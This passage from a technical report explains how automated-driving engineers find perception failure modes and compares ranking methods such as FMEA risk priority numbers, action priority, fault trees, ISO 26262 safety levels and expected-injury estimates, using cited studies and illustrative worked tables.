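2. Software calculates the probabilities from 80% of the data. If the detector missed 200 of 10,000 fully visible cars, for example, the chance of missing such a car is 2%.
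3. The software checks the other 20% and flags scenes with too many outcomes that are rare according to the network.
4. Experts look at the flagged scenes and suggest what else might have caused the errors.
5. The researchers add a suggested condition to the network, recalculate the probabilities, and see whether the software flags fewer scenes.

Suppose a scene contains 30 fully visible cars and the detector misses six of them. If the network estimates a 2% chance of missing each car, the expected number of misses is less than one, so the scene stands out. An expert might then notice that the missed cars were all on a transporter.

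The software flagged 3.7% of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to examine. In one set of 62 scenes flagged for missed objects, the experts suggested new conditions in 33. They made 90 suggestions for those 33 scenes, an average of 2.7 per scene. Heavy traffic and vehicle size came up most often, 20 times each. Eight suggestions concerned mistakes in the labels rather than in detection.

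The researchers retested three of the ten suggestions and also tried removing a condition from the original network:

| Change to the network | Change in the number of flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Add whether the vehicle was parked, stopped or moving | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Add whether the road was a motorway or in a city | −4.2% | Undecided |
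| Remove objects cut off at the edge of the view | +0.5% | Undecided |

The experts could not decide about city roads because only 863 of about 200,500 records came from those roads. They also did not retest vehicle size, although it had come up as often as traffic density.

The method still depends on people to recognise the cause of a failure. The software would probably flag the straight, well-marked Dutch road where an Audi lost both lane lines, but van der Kooij could not explain that failure.

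The method also depends on what the recordings contain. It cannot reveal the effect of snow if nobody recorded any, and it will not flag a condition as unusual if that condition is common in the first 80% of the data. Adee and colleagues add that traffic density might only be a proxy for a third, unidentified factor.

### Language models as analysts

By 2024, researchers had begun using language models to list failure modes faster. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, built free software that uses language models to fill in parts of an STPA. They report high accuracy on analyses that engineers and researchers had already built. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) describes models that look up documents before writing safety requirements, and scores their answers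 partly by similarity to a reference answer. Such comparisons can show that a model saves time, but they give it no credit for finding a failure mode that the human analysts missed, and may count it as a mistake.

A larger test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a weakness in causal reasoning. It gave nine models 1,000 test cases from industrial hazard analyses, all about a car that applies driving force unintentionally. Most scores for naming the people at risk were above 0.9 out of 1. Scores for describing the chain of events leading to the hazard were no higher than 0.2, often because the models left out important details of the situation. Wu and colleagues say the models generally describe hazardous events well, which is hard to reconcile with those low scores. None of the cases involved perception, and newer models may do better.

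A more promising approach is to have an AI model suggest conditions and then test them. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), AI agents generate layouts for a simulated navigation system, and the software records any layout in which the system breaks a safety limit. This can reveal failures that no one had listed. But the agents arrange objects on a simple grid, which can represent clutter and narrow passages but not glare or worn paint.

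### Whether the list can be complete

The methods depend on imagination in different places, and each has its own blind spot:

| Method | What it is good at finding in lane keeping | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP of perception | Lines that are missing, false or intermittent | The road conditions behind them |
| STPA | Bad handovers and conflicts between systems | Anything left out of the control diagram |
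| Search for triggering conditions | Known problems such as worn paint and low sun | Conditions that nobody thought of |
| Bosch method | Errors that known conditions do not explain | Conditions missing from the recordings |

Analysts can complete a HAZOP or STPA in a limited sense, by considering every prompt for every property or command, but in practice they may skip some combinations. Molloy and McDermid include "late" among their prompts but did not apply it to any property in their lane-centring tables, even though a car that detects a bend too late can leave the road.

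Analysts also make mistakes. The same authors' table for emergency braking reverses two effects, listing early braking as the result of overestimating the distance to the car ahead and late braking as the result of underestimating it.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) argues that neither long test drives nor databases of recorded scenarios can rule out factors that have not yet appeared. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous conditions and a car meets each one once in 100 million km on average. It will then meet one of the 1,000 about every 100,000 km. A test fleet that drives 10 million km will have about 100 such encounters, but some will be repeats, so it will find only about 95 of the conditions. Fixing those 95 would remove less than a tenth of the danger.

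The association proposes to work from the physics of each sensor instead. Its camera models cover partly hidden images, low contrast or blur caused by something in the way, and overexposure. A short list of physical effects can cover many causes, including ones nobody has encountered yet. This approach is less useful when the picture is clear but the software misinterprets it, as when a Tesla mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

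Because no list of failure modes is certain to be complete, ISO 21448 also requires manufacturers to monitor their cars after release, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). Monitoring helps only if someone examines the errors that drivers correct, such as the two swerves that Walter Huang probably corrected near the Mountain View gore before his fatal crash.

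## How failure modes are ranked

A team that looks for failure modes in advance can find more than it can deal with at once. Becker and colleagues traced the unsafe commands of one lane-centring system to 1,005 possible causes. Engineers therefore rank failure modes, usually by giving each one a set of scores and combining them. Most of these scores are judgements, even though the results look like measurements. Two reasonable ways of combining the scores can also rank the same failure modes in opposite orders.

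### Severity, occurrence and detection

The car industry's established method for ranking failure modes is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). As *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes it, engineers list what a system has to do, how each function can fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. They then score each failure mode on three scales, usually from 1 to 10. *Severity* is how bad the effect is, *occurrence* is how likely the failure is, and *detection* is how hard the failure or its cause is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives the *risk priority number* (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000.

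During development, detection usually means the chance that tests will reveal a weakness before the car goes on sale. Once the car is on the road, it means whether the car or its driver catches the failure in time. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German carmakers' association, describes an extension of FMEA for this second stage, which scores how often a failure arises in customers' driving and how well the car monitors itself for it. A detector's trouble with faded lines could score well in the development analysis, because testers know about it, and badly in the on-road analysis, because the car gives no warning.

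### An FMEA built from crash reports

*Seviye 3 ve Seviye 4 Otonom Araçlarda FMEA Yöntemi Kullanılarak Risk Öncelik* (Güngör and Kurt, 2025) applies FMEA to 614 of NHTSA's crash reports on Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. Güngör and Kurt coded the causes of each crash and estimated the FMEA scores on scales from 1 to 10. They credit engineers at the carmaker Ford Otosan and lecturers at two Turkish universities with contributing, but they publish only one set of scores, so readers cannot tell whether another team would have given similar ones.

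The study ranks 12 causes twice, by damage to vehicles and other property and by harm to people. These five led both rankings:

| Cause | Crashes (of 614) | RPN for damage | RPN for harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other road users | 513 | 10 × 4 × 7 = 280 | 10 × 2 × 7 = 140 |
| Weather | 84 | 8 × 4 × 6 = 192 | 8 × 2 × 6 = 96 |
| Failings in the traffic system | 5 | 7 × 4 × 6 = 168 | 7 × 3 × 6 = 126 |
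| Communication systems | 13 | 6 × 4 × 6 = 144 | 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 |
| Vehicle and system faults | 63 | 7 × 4 × 5 = 140 | 7 × 3 × 5 = 105 |

The factors in each product are in the order occurrence, severity, detection. None of the 12 causes is a perception error as such. If glare hid a stopped lorry from a car's cameras, the crash could count under weather, vehicle and system faults, or both. The study therefore can't show where perception errors rank.

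The order is also sensitive to individual scores. In the ranking for harm to people, weather scored 2 for severity, and a 3 would have raised its RPN to 144, the highest in that ranking. Severity had no influence on the damage ranking because all 12 causes scored 4. Failings in the traffic system scored higher for occurrence than communication systems did, although they appeared in fewer than half as many crashes.

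Occurrence here is the share of crashes a failure mode contributed to, not its rate per mile. Other road users ranked first because they contributed to 84% of the crashes. Güngör and Kurt take this as a sign that the automation is generally trustworthy, but a fleet that crashed ten times as often could have the same share.

### The mildest failure comes first

The following scores are illustrative. They describe three perception failures in a Level 2 car.

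| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread sign | 6 | 6 | 6 | 216 |
| Missed stationary vehicle | 10 | 3 | 7 | 210 |
| Unclear lane line | 8 | 6 | 4 | 192 |

The failure with the mildest effect ranks first, ahead of one that could kill everyone in the car. Lowering any one of the sign's scores from 6 to 5 reduces its RPN to 180 and puts it last. Changing a single score by one point can put any of the three failures first or last, and two careful engineers could easily differ by that much.

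The order also depends on how finely the analyst divides the failure modes. On Güngör and Kurt's occurrence scale, a 6 means a failure rate of 1 in 80 and a 5 means 1 in 400. Suppose the analyst splits "misread sign" into five equally common kinds. Each now has a rate of 1 in 400 and an RPN of 180, so all five rank below the lane line, although the car misreads as many signs as before.

Listing sign misreadings separately can be useful because some are much worse than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) uses failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to rank individual misreadings, such as reading a 60 km/h limit as 120 km/h. That error should get a higher severity score than reading 60 as 70, and a single entry for all signs would hide the difference.

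The ranking depends just as much on what the analyst counts as one failure. In Salay and colleagues' tests of braking for a stopped car, the detector missed the car in about 1 in 20 uncrowded frames, an occurrence score of 7. The chance of a run of misses long enough to cause a crash was at most about 1 in 10,000 per approach, an occurrence score of 3 or 4. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same scenario and counts any missed car in the region that matters for driving as hazardous. If severity is 10 and detection is 7, the RPN is 490 when each missed frame counts as a failure and 210 or 280 when only dangerous runs count.

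FMEA can also rank the steps of building a detector rather than the detector's mistakes. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides machine learning into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback, and lists ways each can go wrong. For example, a late request for data can leave a model with training pictures from the wrong season. Engineers can act on these entries more directly, but the entries do not show which resulting error on the road would be worst.

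### Why multiplying the scores is doubtful

Severity, occurrence and detection scores are *ordinal*, meaning that a higher score is worse but the steps between scores need not be equal. An occurrence score of 6 counts twice as much in the RPN as a 3, but on Güngör and Kurt's scale a failure that scores 6 happens about 190 times as often (1 in 80 against 1 in 15,000). Severity has the same problem. A death scores 10 and a moderate injury scores 6, but the scale doesn't establish that a death is exactly ten-sixths as bad.

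The table below shows how the three failure modes compare when quantities replace some of the scores. The middle column uses failure rates instead of occurrence scores. The last column also replaces the severity scores, on the assumption that a severity of 8 is 30 times as harmful as a 6 and a 10 is 1,000 times as harmful. Both columns keep the detection scores.

| Failure mode | RPN | With failure rates | With failure rates and harm |
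|---|---|---|---|
| Misread sign | 216 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Missed stationary vehicle | 210 | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| Unclear lane line | 192 | 0.40 | 1.5 |

All three columns use the same judgements. The missed vehicle drops to last place when only occurrence is expressed as a rate, and the sign drops to last place when severity is also expressed as a quantity.

Engineers know about the problem and often keep the RPN anyway. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which applies the method to radiotherapy, notes that its occurrence and detection scales are highly non-linear but still multiplies the scores for consistency and convenience. According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), researchers have turned to machine learning to make the scoring more consistent. A model trained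 on past scores can score the same way every time, but it will also repeat the errors in those scores.

The industry's main reform came in 2019, when VDA and its American counterpart, AIAG, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with *action priority*. Instead of multiplying the three scores, engineers look them up in a table to get a priority of "high", "medium" or "low". The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. If the priority is high, the team must improve the design or its tests, or justify leaving them as they are. By this table, the missed vehicle and the lane line are both high priority, and the misread sign is medium.

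Action priority prevents a lethal failure from ranking below a mild one because of a small difference in the product of their ratings. It still depends on judgement: if an analyst rated the missed vehicle 6 for detection instead of 7, its priority would fall from high to medium, the same as the sign's. The table also has only three priority levels, so it cannot rank one high-priority failure above another.

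*UDMC* (2025), which proposes planning software for city driving, uses another variant that multiplies only severity and occurrence, leaving out detection because no human is there to intervene. This ranks the lane line first with 48, the sign second with 36 and the missed vehicle last with 30. However, a driverless car can still detect some of its own failures and slow down or stop, which this ranking doesn't account for.

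Ratings in words instead of numbers can avoid false precision but still not produce a ranking. The VDA guide's worked example for traffic-sign recognition rates 11 criteria as high, medium or low priority. Nine are high and none are low. An engineer could conclude that sign recognition needs attention, but not what to fix first.

### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A *fault tree* starts from one unwanted event, such as a collision, and works back to the failures that could cause it. At an OR gate, any one of several failures is enough, and at an AND gate, all of them must happen. If the failures are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of their probabilities. The probability at an OR gate is one minus the probability that none of them happens. Engineers can convert the tree into a Bayesian network, which can also be used to find the most likely cause of a collision.

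Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, did this for an automated vehicle. They gave the whole vehicle a budget of 100 FIT (failures per billion hours of operation), or one failure in ten million hours, and reported how much of it each part accounts for:

| Part of the system | FIT | Failures that can cause a collision alone | FIT if every such failure had the same rate |
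|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 46.06 | 8 | 44.4 |
| Weather, roads, communications and cyberattack | 18.93 | 4 | 22.2 |
| Decision-making | 18.85 | 3 | 16.7 |
| Motion control | 16.16 | 3 | 16.7 |

Dai and Kantarci conclude that perception contributes most to collision risk. They single out misclassified objects (6.56 FIT), undetected objects (6.46 FIT), and delayed responses to obstacles (6.56 FIT), though they count the last as decision errors.

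Perception ranks first almost entirely because of how the analysts drew the fault tree. They had no measured failure rates, so they assigned random rates that added up to 100 FIT and repeated the calculation ten times. The perception branch contains eight of the 18 failures that can cause a collision on their own. Three of those eight concern the car's estimate of its own position, which many engineers would list separately. Moving them out would cut perception's share to about 30 FIT.

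The ranking of perception failures is also uncertain. Undetected objects rate only 0.04 FIT higher than ghost objects, but the margin of error on each is more than 0.8 FIT, so a different set of random rates could put another failure first.

Some of the tree's structure also fits perception badly. Sensor failure can cause a collision only if all five kinds of sensor, including the cameras, fail together. With the assigned rates, the chance of that in 10,000 hours is about one in a billion trillion. In a car that relies on cameras alone, glare by itself could have the same effect. The tree treats bad weather and undetected objects as separate causes, although bad weather often causes a detector to miss objects. A Bayesian network can represent that link, but this one copies the tree and so omits it.

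The same arithmetic can be useful when the rates are measured. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework that BMW used for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated chances of a miss are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then about 1 in 90,000. Supporting a similar figure by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops.

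That result depends on the sensors failing independently. If one pedestrian in 10,000 were hidden from two sensors at once, the chance of failure would be about ten times higher. A test of 1,000 encounters would probably not include such a pedestrian.

VDA doubts that engineers can assign probabilities to software faults in a fault tree, because reliable statistics on software errors are usually missing. Werling and colleagues agree that there is no accepted way to measure the reliability of software in general, and they rely on careful development to prevent programming errors. Perception is one of the few kinds of software whose failure rates engineers can estimate, because testers can count a detector's misses.

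### Risk classes in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the standard for broken parts and software faults, ranks hazards by three other quantities:

- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries likely to kill).
- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. E4 means more than 10% of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C1 to C3. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, and C3 means that fewer than 90% could.

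ISO 26262 has a table that converts the ratings for severity, exposure and controllability into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and test the part. Adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower is QM (quality management), meaning the standard requires no special safety measures.

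Suppose a drift out of the lane could be fatal (S3) and the car spends much of its time in situations where that could happen (E4). The class is B if nearly every driver would correct the drift, but D if fewer than 90% would. The class therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how closely drivers watch the road.

Werling and colleagues show how engineers use this at Level 2. A sudden, extreme steering movement is uncontrollable and gets ASIL D, but a simple limit on steering force can prevent it without relying on perception. Engineers expect drivers to correct the gentler drifts that remain, which usually get a QM rating. A misread lane line would get the same lenient rating, as did the hands-off feature that Abbaspour and colleagues analysed. Engineers then need a separate target for such errors under ISO 21448. Werling and colleagues give the example of one lane-keeping failure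 per 1,000 hours, which test drives can check. At Level 3, no driver is watching to correct the gentler drifts, so perception must meet much stricter requirements.

ISO 26262 assigns its risk classes to what the car does, whatever the cause. Leaving the lane is the same hazard whether faded paint or a memory fault caused it. Engineers can therefore use the standard to rank leaving the lane as worse than braking unnecessarily, but not to decide which perception error to fix first.

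### Ranking by expected injuries

Instead of scores, engineers can estimate how many injuries each failure would cause. For short-lived dangers, Werling and colleagues multiply four quantities: how often the situation arises, the chance that the car reacts wrongly, the chance that this leads to a collision, and the chance that the collision injures somebody. With illustrative numbers, the three failure modes look like this:

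| Failure mode | Situations | Chance of the error | Chance of a collision after the error | Chance of serious injury in a collision | Serious injuries per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed stationary vehicle | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 250 |
| Unclear lane line | 1 an hour | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5 | 100 |
| Misread sign | 10 an hour | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 10 |

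These results are in real units, which avoids several of the RPN's problems. Splitting the misread sign into five kinds would give five smaller numbers that still add up to 10. The team can also add up the results for the failure modes and compare the total with human drivers' injury rate, as BMW's framework requires.

The estimates also show which judgements affect the ranking. If drivers failed to correct a lane drift once in 500 times instead of once in 2,000, the unclear lane line would cause 400 serious injuries per billion hours and rank first. A risk priority number (RPN) would hide that assumption in a single score for detection.

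Werling and colleagues first assume that the car reacts wrongly every time a situation occurs. If the expected injuries would still be a small fraction of the acceptable total, they can accept the risk without estimating the error rate.

The main weakness is that the four chances are often linked. Glare can make a detector miss a stopped car and also make it harder for the driver to see. If engineers multiply the average chance of each, they underestimate the danger, because the two failures tend to happen together. Werling and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend dividing such situations into narrower ones, such as driving into low sun, or using cautious estimates.

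### Why the orders disagree

Five rankings of the same three illustrative failures give different results:

| Ranking | Missed stationary vehicle | Unclear lane line | Misread sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPN | 210 | 192 | 216 |
| Severity × occurrence | 30 | 48 | 36 |
| Action priority | High | High | Medium |
| ISO 26262 class | B | C | A |
| Serious injuries per billion hours | 250 | 100 | 10 |

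The ISO 26262 classes are based on assumed ratings of S3, E2 and C3 for the missed vehicle, S3, E4 and C2 for the lane line, and S2, E4 and C1 for the sign. The missed vehicle gets a lower class than the lane line because cars seldom encounter a stopped vehicle in their lane.

The methods disagree partly because they have different purposes. An RPN is meant to direct a team's effort, so it includes how often the error occurs now. An ASIL sets how rare the error must become, so it leaves out the current error rate. It is a mistake to treat an ASIL as a list of the most common dangers or an RPN as a measure of risk.

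The methods also account for the driver differently. ISO 26262 scores controllability directly, and the injury estimate includes the driver's effect on the chance of a collision. An RPN accounts for the driver only if the analyst interprets detection as covering what happens on the road.

Rankings from data also have weaknesses. The crossing simulations cover only one junction, and the disengagement reports rely on the companies' own wording. The rank of a single recorded error can also depend on the surrounding traffic. In one scene that Kaul and colleagues analysed, the detector missed a car directly ahead for 38 frames. Avoiding it by braking would have required 10 metres per second squared, the highest value their measure allows, while a gentle lane change would have required only about 0.5. The error is therefore critical only if the next lane is occupied.

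In the illustrative comparison, the misread sign ranks first only by RPN, which is a good reason to distrust that result. The missed vehicle and the lane-line error are harder to rank against each other because their order depends mainly on how often drivers correct a drift. BMW's framework uses sensitivity analysis to find such factors. Engineers vary each uncertain number and see how much the estimated risk changes, which shows whether they should improve the system or collect more data first.
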